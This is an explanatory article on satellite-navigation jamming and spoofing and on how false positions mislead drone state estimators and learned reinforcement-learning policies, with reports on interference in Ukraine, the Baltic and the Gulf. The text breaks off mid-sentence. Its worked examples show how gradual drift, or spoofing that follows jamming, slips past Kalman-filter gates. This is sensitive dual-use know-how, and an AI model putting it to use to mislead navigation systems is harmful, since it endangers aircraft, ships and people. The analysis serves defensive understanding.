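# Satellite navigation jamming and spoofing as a cause of failure in learned drone navigation and coordination

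## How does satellite navigation work, and how do jamming and spoofing break it?

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a constellation of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver work out its position, its speed and the time. Four such systems cover the whole Earth: the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. Most drones that fly outdoors carry a receiver and use its output for functions such as following a route, staying out of closed airspace and returning home. Drones that fly in groups often send each other their GNSS positions.

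On some drones, mostly experimental ones, a learned policy makes some of the decisions. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the drone's measurements into its next action. A training program adjusts the policy by trial and error, rather than a programmer writing its rules.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver gives a poor position or none at all. Spoofing sends fake satellite signals, so the receiver reports a false position or time. Both are now common around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Whether a wrong position leads a drone to make a wrong decision depends on every step between the antenna and the motors, beginning with the receiver's measurement of time.

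### Position from travel times

Each satellite broadcasts its own repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it best matches the incoming signal. The shift gives the signal's travel time, which is multiplied by the speed of light to get a distance. On the basic civilian GPS signal, the code has 1,023 steps and repeats every millisecond, so each step lasts slightly less than a microsecond, or about 300 metres at the speed of light. According to the textbook chapter *Stand-Alone Positioning*, a receiver can generally time the steps with a precision equivalent to a fraction of a metre.

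Engineers call the result a pseudorange, because clock errors contaminate it. Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *GNSS Basic Observables*, give the full equation, which shortens to

$$R_i = \rho_i + c\,(dt_r - dt_i) + e_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the pseudorange to satellite $i$, $\rho_i$ the true distance, $c$ the speed of light, $dt_r$ the error of the receiver's clock and $dt_i$ the error of the satellite's clock. The last term, $e_i$, collects delays in the atmosphere and the electronics, reflections from nearby surfaces, and noise. The receiver's position sits inside the true distance:

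$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2}$$

Each satellite broadcasts its coordinates and clock error, and standard models remove much of the atmospheric delay. The four remaining unknowns are the receiver's coordinates, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and its clock error. Each satellite provides one equation, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A receiver needs one extra satellite to solve for its clock error, because light travels so fast that even a tiny timing error causes a large distance error. Light covers 299,792,458 × 0.000001 metres, or about 300 metres, in one microsecond, so a receiver clock that runs one microsecond ahead makes every pseudorange about 300 metres too long. Solving for the clock error along with the position removes this problem, which is one reason why, as Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* explains, a receiver can use an ordinary quartz clock.

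Receivers commonly solve the equations by starting from a guessed position. The receiver calculates the pseudoranges it would measure there, compares them with the real ones, adjusts the guess to shrink the differences, and repeats. An error that is equal in all the pseudoranges changes only the clock term, while errors that differ between satellites change the position. The calculation doesn't depend on who sent the signals, so four or more counterfeit signals that are consistent with each other give a solution that fits as well as one from real signals.

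### Weak signals in a public format

The satellites orbit more than 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the thermal noise in the receiver. According to *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a set of slides hosted by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), a GPS satellite transmits at about 50 watts, and the specified minimum at the receiver is −158.5 decibel-watts, or roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A second set of UNOOSA slides, *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, compares receiving the signal to trying to see a light bulb from 23,000 kilometres away. By the same slides' calculation, the signal from a phone mast one kilometre away arrives about a billion times stronger.

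A receiver can pick a satellite's weak signal out of the noise only because it knows the signal's code. It matches the incoming signal against that code over many code steps, which adds up the signal while the noise largely averages out. A nearby transmitter of modest power can raise the noise beyond what this method can overcome.

Civilian signals can be counterfeited because their format is public. The US Federal Aviation Administration's briefing *GPS Interference* adds that the GPS signal is neither encrypted nor authenticated, and that most devices accept whatever they receive. Military signals are encrypted, and protection for civilian signals is slowly improving. Galileo now cryptographically signs the data in its open signal, which, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), greatly lowers the risk of forged navigation data.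 A signature does not prevent jamming or stop someone from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it.

### What interference does to a receiver

Jamming lowers the carrier-to-noise ratio, the standard measure of how strong a satellite's signal is relative to noise. As the ratio falls, the receiver's timing measurements get noisier, and then it loses satellites one after another. With fewer than four, it can't compute a position. The loss is often intermittent. In one test that Zeng and colleagues cite, a commercial receiver under two levels of strong jamming produced valid positions only 16% and 14% of the time.

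Rebroadcasting real signals, which specialists call meaconing, is the simplest form of spoofing. The signals are genuine, only late. Since the extra delay is the same for every satellite, the pseudorange equation puts it into the clock term, and the receiver computes the position of the antenna that first picked the signals up. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) points out that a receiver with an accurate clock and a recent known position may notice the sudden step in time. (A false time also does harm of its own, to radio links and to anything drones must do in step.)

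Other spoofers generate their signals from scratch. In abrupt spoofing, the false position is far from the true one from the start, so the reported track jumps. In gradual spoofing, the false position starts at or near the true one and slowly moves away. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) rates gradual spoofing as especially hard to detect because it looks like the natural drift of GPS positions and stays below fixed alarm thresholds.

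A failed spoofing attempt can look like jamming. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, sort the outcomes of spoofing by which signals the receiver measures. If the false signals are too weak to capture the receiver, they act as added noise. If it measures a mixture of real and false signals, the measurements are inconsistent, and it may report a biased position, a completely false one or none at all; which one is hard to predict. The receiver computes a false position without internal contradictions only when every measurement comes from false signals. The survey covers smartphones, but its scheme is intended for receivers in general. It also describes two tests by one research team. In the first, three phones tracked the forged signals but often left them out of the position calculation, so they either lost satellite positioning or showed no effect. In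 a later test of 18 phones under harder conditions, the team found the phones far more likely to report the false location.

Spoofing can also leave traces in the raw signal. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) plot the carrier-to-noise ratio against the total radio power at the antenna, using a receiver that costs less than 400 dollars. Jamming raises the power and lowers the ratio. A spoofer that covers a wide area cannot match the expected signal strength everywhere at once, so the two measurements become inconsistent. Because a spoofer may keep the carrier-to-noise ratio at normal values, the group never relies on that ratio alone. They tested the method in 2024 at Jammertest, an open-air trial in Norway, but on monitoring stations and not in flight. On most drones, the software that decides where to fly gets only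 a position, a time and a few quality figures, not these measurements.

### From the receiver to the flight controller

The receiver's position usually passes through a state estimator before it affects steering. The estimator is a filter that combines satellite, inertial and other measurements into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (how the drone is tilted and pointed). It is usually an extended Kalman filter, which PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs by default. PX4's filter uses accelerometer and gyroscope readings, supplied at least 100 times a second, to predict how the drone has moved. Small inertial errors add up and make the prediction drift, so the filter uses satellite positions to correct it.

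GNSS data must pass two checks before it is used in the navigation estimate, one of which is on quality. By default, PX4 accepts the data only after ten continuous seconds with at least six satellites, an estimated horizontal error below 3 metres and an estimated speed error below 0.5 metres per second. A good receiver in the open typically picks up 14 satellites and reports an error of 0.8 metres. Jamming reduces the satellite count and increases the estimated errors, whereas successful spoofing can leave all these figures looking excellent.

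The other check compares each measurement with the prediction. Engineers call the difference the innovation. If $\hat{x}$ is the predicted position, $z$ the position from the receiver and $\sigma$ the standard deviation the filter expects for their difference, the filter uses the measurement only when

$$|z-\hat{x}| \le g\,\sigma$$

where $g$ is a limit, or gate, that the designer sets. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, logs the outcome as a ratio: as ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* explains, below 1 the measurement counts and above 1 the filter rejects it. An accepted measurement then moves the estimate part of the way towards itself:

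$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K\,(z-\hat{x})$$

The fraction $K$ lies between 0 and 1. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, it depends on the filter's assumed error relative to the measurement error.

A small example shows what the gate catches. Suppose a drone hovers, its inertial prediction is perfect, $\sigma$ is 1 metre and $K$ is 0.2. If the gate is 5 standard deviations, the figure a user quotes in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a thread on the PX4 forum, the limit is 5 metres. In one case the receiver's position jumps by 40 metres at once, and in the other it drifts away by half a metre with each reading. The last column gives the position offset $b$, the difference between the drone's reported and true positions.

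| Case | Error in GNSS position | Innovation | Result | Offset $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, 1st reading | 40 m | 40 m | rejected | 0 m |
| Drift, 1st reading | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | used | 0.1 m |
| Drift, 10th reading | 5 m | 2.2 m | used | 3.2 m |
| Drift, 80th reading | 40 m | 2.5 m | used | 38 m |

The drift passes the check because each accepted reading shifts the prediction towards the false position, so the next reading is compared with a prediction that is already wrong. The innovation never rises above 2.5 metres, half the limit, yet the drone ends up 38 metres from its estimated position. A real filter also checks velocity and adjusts $K$ over time, so real numbers differ. The weakness is hard to remove because the same mechanism corrects genuine inertial drift.

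The filter does not reject GPS data indefinitely, because after a long outage its own prediction may be wrong. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, ArduPilot resets the estimate to the GPS position if the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about seven seconds. A separate failsafe may act sooner: when two of the three disagreement figures for compass, position and velocity stay above a threshold for one second, a drone in an automatic mode lands by default. PX4 in its default mode also resets to GNSS after a timeout if it has no other source of position, and its documentation warns that switching GNSS on in mid-flight while the data are faulty will move the estimate to the false position. A dead-reckoning mode avoids such resets as long as another source of position or velocity is working. (Dead reckoning means estimating position by adding up measured motion from a known start.)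 Neither mode helps if the data are already false when the drone starts up, because the filter then has no earlier estimate to compare them with.

A flight controller or learned policy then uses the position estimate to decide how the drone should move. A conventional controller subtracts the estimated position from the desired one and commands a motion that reduces the difference. If the estimate is off by 38 metres, a hovering drone will fly 38 metres away from its intended position, and the controller will then calculate an error of zero. A learned policy can use the same estimate in more complicated ways.

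### The learned part

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, trained a policy in simulation to fly a drone to a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The policy's observation, meaning the numbers it gets at each step, describes where the goal and the obstacle are relative to the drone and how fast the obstacle moves. The drone's position comes from simulated satellite pseudoranges, and the obstacle broadcasts its position by radio. An error in the drone's position therefore shifts both the goal and the obstacle in the observation.

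The policy outputs an action, which here is three numbers that set how strongly and in which direction the path bends around the obstacle. After each action, the simulator returns a single score called the reward. Each step subtracts points in proportion to the distance left to the goal, passing within 0.4 metres of the obstacle subtracts more, a collision subtracts between one and two points, and reaching the goal adds three. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Panda and Guo's drone trained for 200 flights of up to 500 steps each, starting with random actions. Trial and error on this scale causes many crashes, so most such training takes place in simulation.

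Next to the policy their method trains a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come if the drone takes action $a$ after observation $o$:

$$Q(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

$r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ is the one after it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less; at their setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function serves mainly to improve the policy during training. It takes the same observations as the policy, so it also receives any false position.

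Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same procedure to several drones at once. Each drone has a policy, often identical to the others', and its observations usually include the positions its neighbours report. The group may share one reward, for instance for covering an area without collisions. Because all the policies change together during training, each drone learns to respond to the others' behaviour as well as to the physics. Sharing positions means that one drone's false position can enter its neighbours' observations, but it also lets the group compare positions, and some proposed spoofing detectors use such comparisons.

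A policy behaves well in conditions like those it was trained in. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a learned system trained on and the data it meets in use. Panda and Guo simulated satellite measurements with random errors that averaged to zero. When they then pulled the drone's estimated position steadily away from its true position, the value function's outputs clearly fell, a sign that the observations no longer matched those of normal flight.

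Some shifts are harder to detect. The policy may have met an observation that puts the goal 50 metres to the north thousands of times in training. If the drone's position is false, the same observation can occur when the goal is really 50 metres to the east, and the policy cannot detect the error without another source of position. A position that is missing, frozen or wildly scattered is a more obvious departure from training, unless the designers included such failures.

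Jamming and spoofing affect the software that relies on satellite positions in different ways. Jamming makes the data missing or visibly poor, so the software can respond. The estimator can fall back on inertial prediction, and the autopilot can land the drone. Successful spoofing supplies false positions at the usual rate, with plenty of satellites and small error figures reported.

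## How widespread is the interference in Ukraine and the Middle East?

Most public figures on interference come from airliners and ships because both constantly broadcast their positions, airliners through a system called ADS-B and ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Anyone with a suitable radio can collect these messages and spot obvious errors, such as a dozen ships reporting positions at an airport. Military drones don't broadcast their positions publicly, and the armies that fly them rarely publish flight logs. The public figures are therefore a much better guide to where and when interference occurs than to how it affects drones.

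### Airliners and ships as sensors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, counted 36,253 interference events in a regional report covering January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), 25,756 of them were jamming and 10,497 were spoofing, and spoofing reports were growing far faster. The Middle East and Europe had the most events. An ICAO working group separately estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024, about four times the regional report's spoofing count for 21 months. The two counts use different data, but the size of the gap suggests that filed reports include only a small part of the interference that occurs.

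Interference may affect a drone more or less than an airliner in the same area, partly because their receivers can differ. *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, as saying that every airliner's built-in receiver uses only the original civilian GPS signal. Many ships have the same limitation, while modern phones use all four satellite systems. A drone with a phone-like receiver may still be able to determine its position where an airliner can't, unless the interference covers the other signals too.

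Height matters as well. Satellite navigation uses frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides distant transmitters. Over flat ground, a receiver at a height of $h$ metres has a ground-level transmitter in view out to about

$$d \approx 4.1\sqrt{h}\ \text{kilometres}$$

The radio horizon is about 410 kilometres away for an airliner at 10,000 metres and about 41 kilometres away for a drone at 100 metres, so an airliner can pick up interference that never reaches a drone flying low beneath it. Maps made from airliner data also have a large gap over Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022.

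### From the front line to the Baltic

Satellites fill part of the gap, because many carry GNSS receivers. Stepanets (2026), in *Jamming that even satellites can hear*, summarises a study in which researchers at the Technical University of Denmark analysed five years of data from satellites 400 to 1,336 kilometres up. They counted a measurement as jammed when the carrier-to-noise ratio fell by more than 3 decibels (roughly half). Faint signs of jamming appear in the data in 2022, followed by a sharp increase in 2024. For one satellite, Swarm A, the number of jammed map cells rose from 530 in 2023 to 1,779 in the first five months of 2026, and the average number of jammed measurements per cell rose from 10 to 663.

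The affected area is thousands of kilometres across, and its centre lies close to the Russia–Ukraine border, at about 51° north and 36° east. The researchers think the pattern points to one or more powerful sources on the ground, but the centre of the area isn't necessarily where a transmitter is.

Airliner data show the worst interference in different places than the satellite study does. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) describes a map for 3 November 2026 by the open-source project ItaMilRadar. The heaviest interference follows NATO's borders with Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, including the area around Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Interference looks milder over western Russia and occupied Crimea. The difference from the satellite study probably reflects where airliners fly more than where the transmitters are.

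In August 2026, Denmark observed more and longer disruptions to satellite navigation than ever before, and the crew of one cargo ship in the Baltic Sea reported losing GPS for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and southern Gotland. From 21 to 23 November, interference spread across the Stockholm area, Gotland, the Åland Islands and Tallinn, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Electronic Warfare Pressure on NATO’s Northern Flank* (2026).

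Who caused the November disruption is still disputed. ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026) reports that Swedish authorities called it exceptional but had no evidence against a particular state. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) cites a Danish naval officer who points mostly to Russia and an analyst who suspects a ship that had switched off its tracker.

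Most experts blame Russia for the region's longer-running interference. Six European countries reported almost 123,000 affected flights to ICAO, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies*. In the same piece, Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, argues that interference from Kaliningrad or the Estonian border is more likely offensive than defensive because it is so far from the fighting.

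### Ukrainian drones off course

Since March 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones sent to attack ports and refineries in north-western Russia have repeatedly ended up in NATO countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the early cases. A drone came down in Lithuania on 23 March. On 25 March one crashed in Latvia and another hit a smokestack at the Auvere power plant in Estonia, and on 29 March two came down in Finland. On 7 May a drone struck an empty oil tank at Rēzekne in Latvia, setting off a political crisis that ended with the government's resignation.

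On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first time NATO had downed a drone in Baltic airspace, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says*. The incidents have continued. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night in November.

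Ukraine's government says that Russia deliberately diverts the drones using electronic warfare. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) of Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies call Russian interference only the likely cause of the March crashes. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* reports that an investigation by the British newspaper *The Telegraph* traced the diversions to spoofing from Kaliningrad.

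Transmitters in Kaliningrad are unlikely to explain every case. Rēzekne is about 470 kilometres from the city and Auvere about 680, and both drones came from farther east, in Russia. By the formula above, a drone over Rēzekne would have to fly at an altitude of about 13 kilometres to be in line of sight of a ground transmitter in Kaliningrad. Transmitters nearer the route seem more plausible for these two drones.

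It is also unclear how many of these drones received a false position, because a drone that is only jammed can drift across a border while continuing on inertial navigation. Flight logs would show which happened, but neither side has published any. The share of drones that stray seems low. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that Ukraine had launched hundreds towards north-western Russia and that relatively few entered Baltic or Finnish airspace. It is unknown how many missed their targets inside Russia.

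### Lima

Ukraine runs a large interference system of its own, called Lima and made by the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems. It uses antennas around Kyiv and elsewhere to jam and spoof the receivers of incoming Russian drones and missiles. Phones and cars in Kyiv also receive the false signals, and often show their location as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 kilometres away. According to *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles* (Melkozerova, 2026), the armed forces began using the system in July 2024, extended it to civilian infrastructure in October 2025, and had received more than 400 units by May 2026.

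Ukraine switches Lima on during attacks, though in the autumn of 2026 some alerts lasted most of the day. It leaves satellite signals alone the rest of the time because daily life depends on them, according to *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), a post by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. A drone over Kyiv can therefore receive clean signals one night and false ones the next.

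Cascade says that Lima diverted 30 cruise missiles and 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026), which draws partly on a *New York Times* report of 11 November, reports these figures but says that international media have not independently verified them. RNTF warns that governments at war sometimes give the press false information about navigation.

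The figure of 10,000 drones diverted by Lima can be roughly checked against the number Russia launched. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The foundation's interception rates and its counts of drones that got through imply about 4,400 launches in January and 6,100 in March. The quarter's total was then between 15,000 and 16,000, of which Ukraine stopped roughly 13,500. If Lima diverted 10,000, it accounted for about three quarters of the drones stopped. That share seems hard to reconcile with the foundation's account of February, which credits interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, with around a third of all interceptions. Guns, missiles and aircraft also stopped some.

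The figures are consistent only if some drones appear in both counts, or if the foundation's one-third figure includes only drones that were physically shot down. Cascade's claim is possible, but it would make Lima by far Ukraine's most productive air defence.

The effect of interference also changes within months as each side adapts. Russia's Kometa antennas combine several small antennas to filter out false signals. In early 2025 an improved version made the existing Limas ineffective, and Cascade needed three months to develop a countermeasure. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) tracks the hit rate of Russia's Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones and decoys that make up most of these launches. The hit rate was about 3% of launches in January and February 2025, 9% in March, and between 11% and 19% for the rest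 of the year. Anokhin attributes the rise partly to better antennas, along with shorter routes, live cameras and the large number of drones.

### The Gulf

In the Middle East, too, much of the interference is defensive. Humphreys says Israel jammed and spoofed signals over its own territory for a year in 2024. Iran did the same after its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, according to Couronne and Malsang, and in 2026 the Gulf states turned their systems towards their own shores to ward off Iran's satellite-guided Shahed drones.

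Within 24 hours of the start of the war on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* by the ship-tracking company Windward. Windward found at least 21 new clusters of disturbed AIS signals. Ships falsely appeared at airports, at the Barakah nuclear power plant and on land in Iran, and hundreds more seemed to sail in circles. One oil tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six areas in a day.

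A second tracking company, Kpler, reached a similar number, about 1,000 ships. Kpler's analyst said this was about half of the vessels in the area, but Windward puts the normal number at roughly 10,000, which would make it about a tenth. The two companies are presumably counting different waters or different kinds of vessel, so the absolute number is safer to use than either share.

The ship data have other weaknesses. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* notes that some operators respond by switching AIS off, which removes their ships from the data where the interference is worst. The collapse in traffic through the Strait of Hormuz does not measure the interference either, because missile and drone attacks were the main reason for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War*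 (2026).

### How many drones does interference bring down?

Anokhin counts 54,538 Shahed-type drones launched in 2025, 7,263 hits and 47,275 interceptions. The number of interceptions is exactly launches minus hits, so it includes every drone that failed to hit anything, whether a missile destroyed it, a false position led it into a field or its engine failed. Ukrainian military reports use a separate term, "locationally lost", for weapons that vanish without a confirmed shootdown, but the term doesn't specify the cause.

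Many loss figures also combine two kinds of radio failure, loss of the control link and loss of satellite positioning. A small drone at the front usually has a pilot who steers it by live video over a radio link, and if jamming cuts that link, the pilot loses the drone even when its satellite position is accurate. A Shahed on a preset route needs no pilot but depends heavily on satellite positioning. Drones that run learned policies on board are closer to the Shahed, since they can keep flying without a pilot, although a group that shares positions still needs radio links between its members.

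It is unclear which kind of failure the best-known success rate for Lima measures. NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that Ukrainian commanders report suppressing 70% to 95% of "radio-guided" drones in the area Lima covers. That term normally means remotely piloted drones, but the rest of the summary is about false coordinates.

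A clear example of the other kind came on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet. The block did not involve satellite navigation, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that it weakened Russia's ability to hit supply lines far behind the front. The two kinds are getting harder to tell apart because, as Anokhin notes, more and more Shahed-type drones carry cameras and modems that let an operator steer them.

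None of these sources gives a number for drones lost to satellite navigation interference alone. Cascade's figures come closest, and Cascade sells the system.

### One flight through interference

None of the reports mentions a drone flown by a learned policy, but they do describe the interference such a drone would face. The order of events matters as much as the size of the errors. Suppose a drone flies 100 kilometres north. When it loses satellite signals, it drifts by 2 kilometres per 100 kilometres flown, the rate Melkozerova gives for Russian long-range weapons. A spoofer then shifts its reported position 2 kilometres east. The distances are invented, but Lima's developers describe shifts of several kilometres.

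| Stretch of the flight | What the receiver reports | Size of the offset $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 km, clean signal | true position | a few metres |
| 40–70 km, jamming | nothing, or scattered positions | grows to about 600 m |
| 70–90 km, spoofing | a steady position 2 km too far east | about 2 km |
| 90–100 km, recovery | true position again | 2 km, then a few metres |

Jamming makes the spoofing that follows more dangerous. While satellite positions are missing, the state estimator's expected error grows, and so does its limit for accepting new measurements. In the hovering example earlier, a limit of five standard deviations came to 5 metres. If the expected error has reached 600 metres, the same rule accepts any position within 3 kilometres of the estimate, including the false one. The estimate then jumps almost all the way to the false position, because the filter now gives the receiver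 far more weight than its own prediction. The drone calculates that it is 2 kilometres east of its route and turns west to correct an error that doesn't exist.

Recovery can also go wrong when the filter's estimated uncertainty is too low. After 20 kilometres of steady false positions, this uncertainty is small again, so the filter accepts only positions close to its own estimate. When the true signals return, they differ from that estimate by 2 kilometres, and the filter rejects them until a timeout forces a reset. The reported position then jumps although the drone has flown smoothly, and the goal's relative position in the policy's input shifts by 2 kilometres between one step and the next.

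In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, a Ukrainian commander says that Lima can leave a missile's receiver with wrong satellite data long after the missile has left the area. The article adds that Russian weapons, including Shaheds, can also navigate by their own motion or by sight, but default to satellite positions whenever these seem available. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, says that much spoofing works by sending wrong timing information.

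A real flight may go through these stages in a different order or repeat some of them. Inside GNSS describes jagged ship tracks in the Gulf that reflect repeated loss and recovery of the signal, and the tanker off Qatar appeared at several false positions within a day. A simulator that adds only random errors averaging to zero, as Panda and Guo's did during training, reproduces only the first row of the table.

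## How does a false position mislead a learned policy on one drone?

Suppose a drone has to fly to a point $g$. Its true position is $p$, but its state estimator reports $p+b$, where $b$ is the position offset. The policy's observation contains the vector from the reported position to the goal, $g-(p+b)$, and the drone flies until that vector is zero. It therefore stops at

$$p = g-b$$

If $b$ is 30 metres to the east, the drone stops 30 metres west of the goal, while its observation shows that it has arrived.

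The offset also shifts anything else that the drone locates by coordinates. A mast at position $o$ on a stored map appears in the observation at $o-(p+b)$, 30 metres west of its real place. The drone then avoids empty space, and a route planned to pass 30 metres east of the mast leads straight into it. A camera measures $o-p$ directly, so the offset doesn't affect its measurement.

| Object | How the drone locates it | Effect of a 30-metre offset to the east |
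|---|---|---|
| Goal | coordinates | drone stops 30 m west of it |
| Mast on a stored map | coordinates | drone avoids a spot 30 m west of it |
| Aircraft broadcasting its true position | coordinates by radio | drone avoids a spot 30 m west of it |
| Tree in view | onboard camera | none |

The last row needs a qualification. Many learned policies feed the camera's depth image and the direction to the goal into one network, so a wrong goal direction can change the action even when the image is correct. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, found in simulation that a false position could make a drone using such a policy hit an obstacle despite its camera.

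### True states and altered observations

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. In the basic version the policy sees the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, changed that one part. A function $\nu$ alters the state before the policy sees it, and the world carries on from the true state:

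$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t$ from the altered state $\nu(s_t)$, but the next state and the reward $r_t$ depend on the true state $s_t$. The altered state must lie within a set $B(s_t)$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and hits a wall. For the drone, $\nu$ adds $b$ to the position and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and $B(s_t)$ might allow every position within 30 metres of the true one.

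The drone in the example earns nothing for reaching the goal, because the true reward depends on its actual position. The drone has no access to the true reward during a flight, and if its software calculated a reward from the reported position, the score would be perfect.

A false position is a different problem from a change in the drone's dynamics. A heavier load or a worn motor changes $P$, the way actions lead to new states, but the policy still sees the true state. Researchers use the term "robust reinforcement learning" for both problems, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them. When an overloaded drone sinks below its path, the policy observes the error and can add thrust. With a false position, the drone can be in the wrong place while its observation shows it at the goal, and if a gust pushed it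 onto the real goal, the policy would fly it away again. Training with many loads and winds therefore does little to prepare a policy for spoofing.

False observations also remove some guarantees of the usual theory. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as every other policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail when the observations are false. In their three-state example, the normally best policy makes the wrong choice every time and gets no reward, while a random policy still gets some. Sometimes no policy is best from every starting state. Their analysis assumes that the alteration depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time, which fits a fixed offset but not a drifting one.

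### Unfamiliar inputs and ordinary false ones

A false position can cause two failures. In the first, the observation lies outside the training data. For example, a policy may have trained only on flights within a kilometre of the goal. If the receiver reports a position in Peru, as receivers in Kyiv have done, the goal appears to be on another continent. Training never corrected the network's outputs for such inputs, so both the action and the value estimate can be almost anything.

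The 30-metre offset causes the second failure, in which the observation resembles those in training but is false. The policy's action and value estimate would both be correct if the drone were at the reported position.

A fixed offset is hard to notice because it cancels out of the drone's reported motion:

$$(p_{t+1}+b)-(p_t+b) = p_{t+1}-p_t$$

The reported track has the correct speed, turns and response to each command, and it agrees with the accelerometers. The reported motion differs from the real motion only while the offset is growing.

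Several remedies can address unfamiliar inputs, because the problem is detectable in the input itself. Engineers can train the policy on a wider range of observations, limit how sharply its actions change between inputs, reject inputs that look unlike the training data, or watch the value estimates for sudden changes. Handling an input that looks ordinary but is false requires either information that doesn't come from the satellites, such as a landmark in a camera image, or a safety margin as large as the possible offset. One spoofing episode can cause both failures, for instance when a small offset grows until the observations no longer resemble any training flight.

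### Training on gradually stronger perturbations

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a policy on altered observations and then tested it on spoofing that was absent from its training, in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*. The simulated avoidance task is similar to the one in Panda and Guo's paper, so an offset again shifts the goal and the obstacles together. The straight line from start to goal is about 13 simulation units long, and the drone has a protective radius of 1.5 units.

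Training starts with an opponent, a second policy that interferes with the drone's actions. The drone carries out a mixture of the two policies' choices:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{drone}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{opponent}}$$

In the first version of the paper, $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best among the values tried. Both policies share one value function (the critic). This stage makes the policy steadier, but the policy still receives true observations.

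Next, the training program alters the observations. Within a limit $\varepsilon$, it searches for the change that most harms an ordinary policy, and it raises the limit in steps of 0.25. Researchers call such a sequence from easier to harder tasks a curriculum. At each level the program adjusts the critic by means of the temporal-difference error, which compares two estimates of the same future reward:

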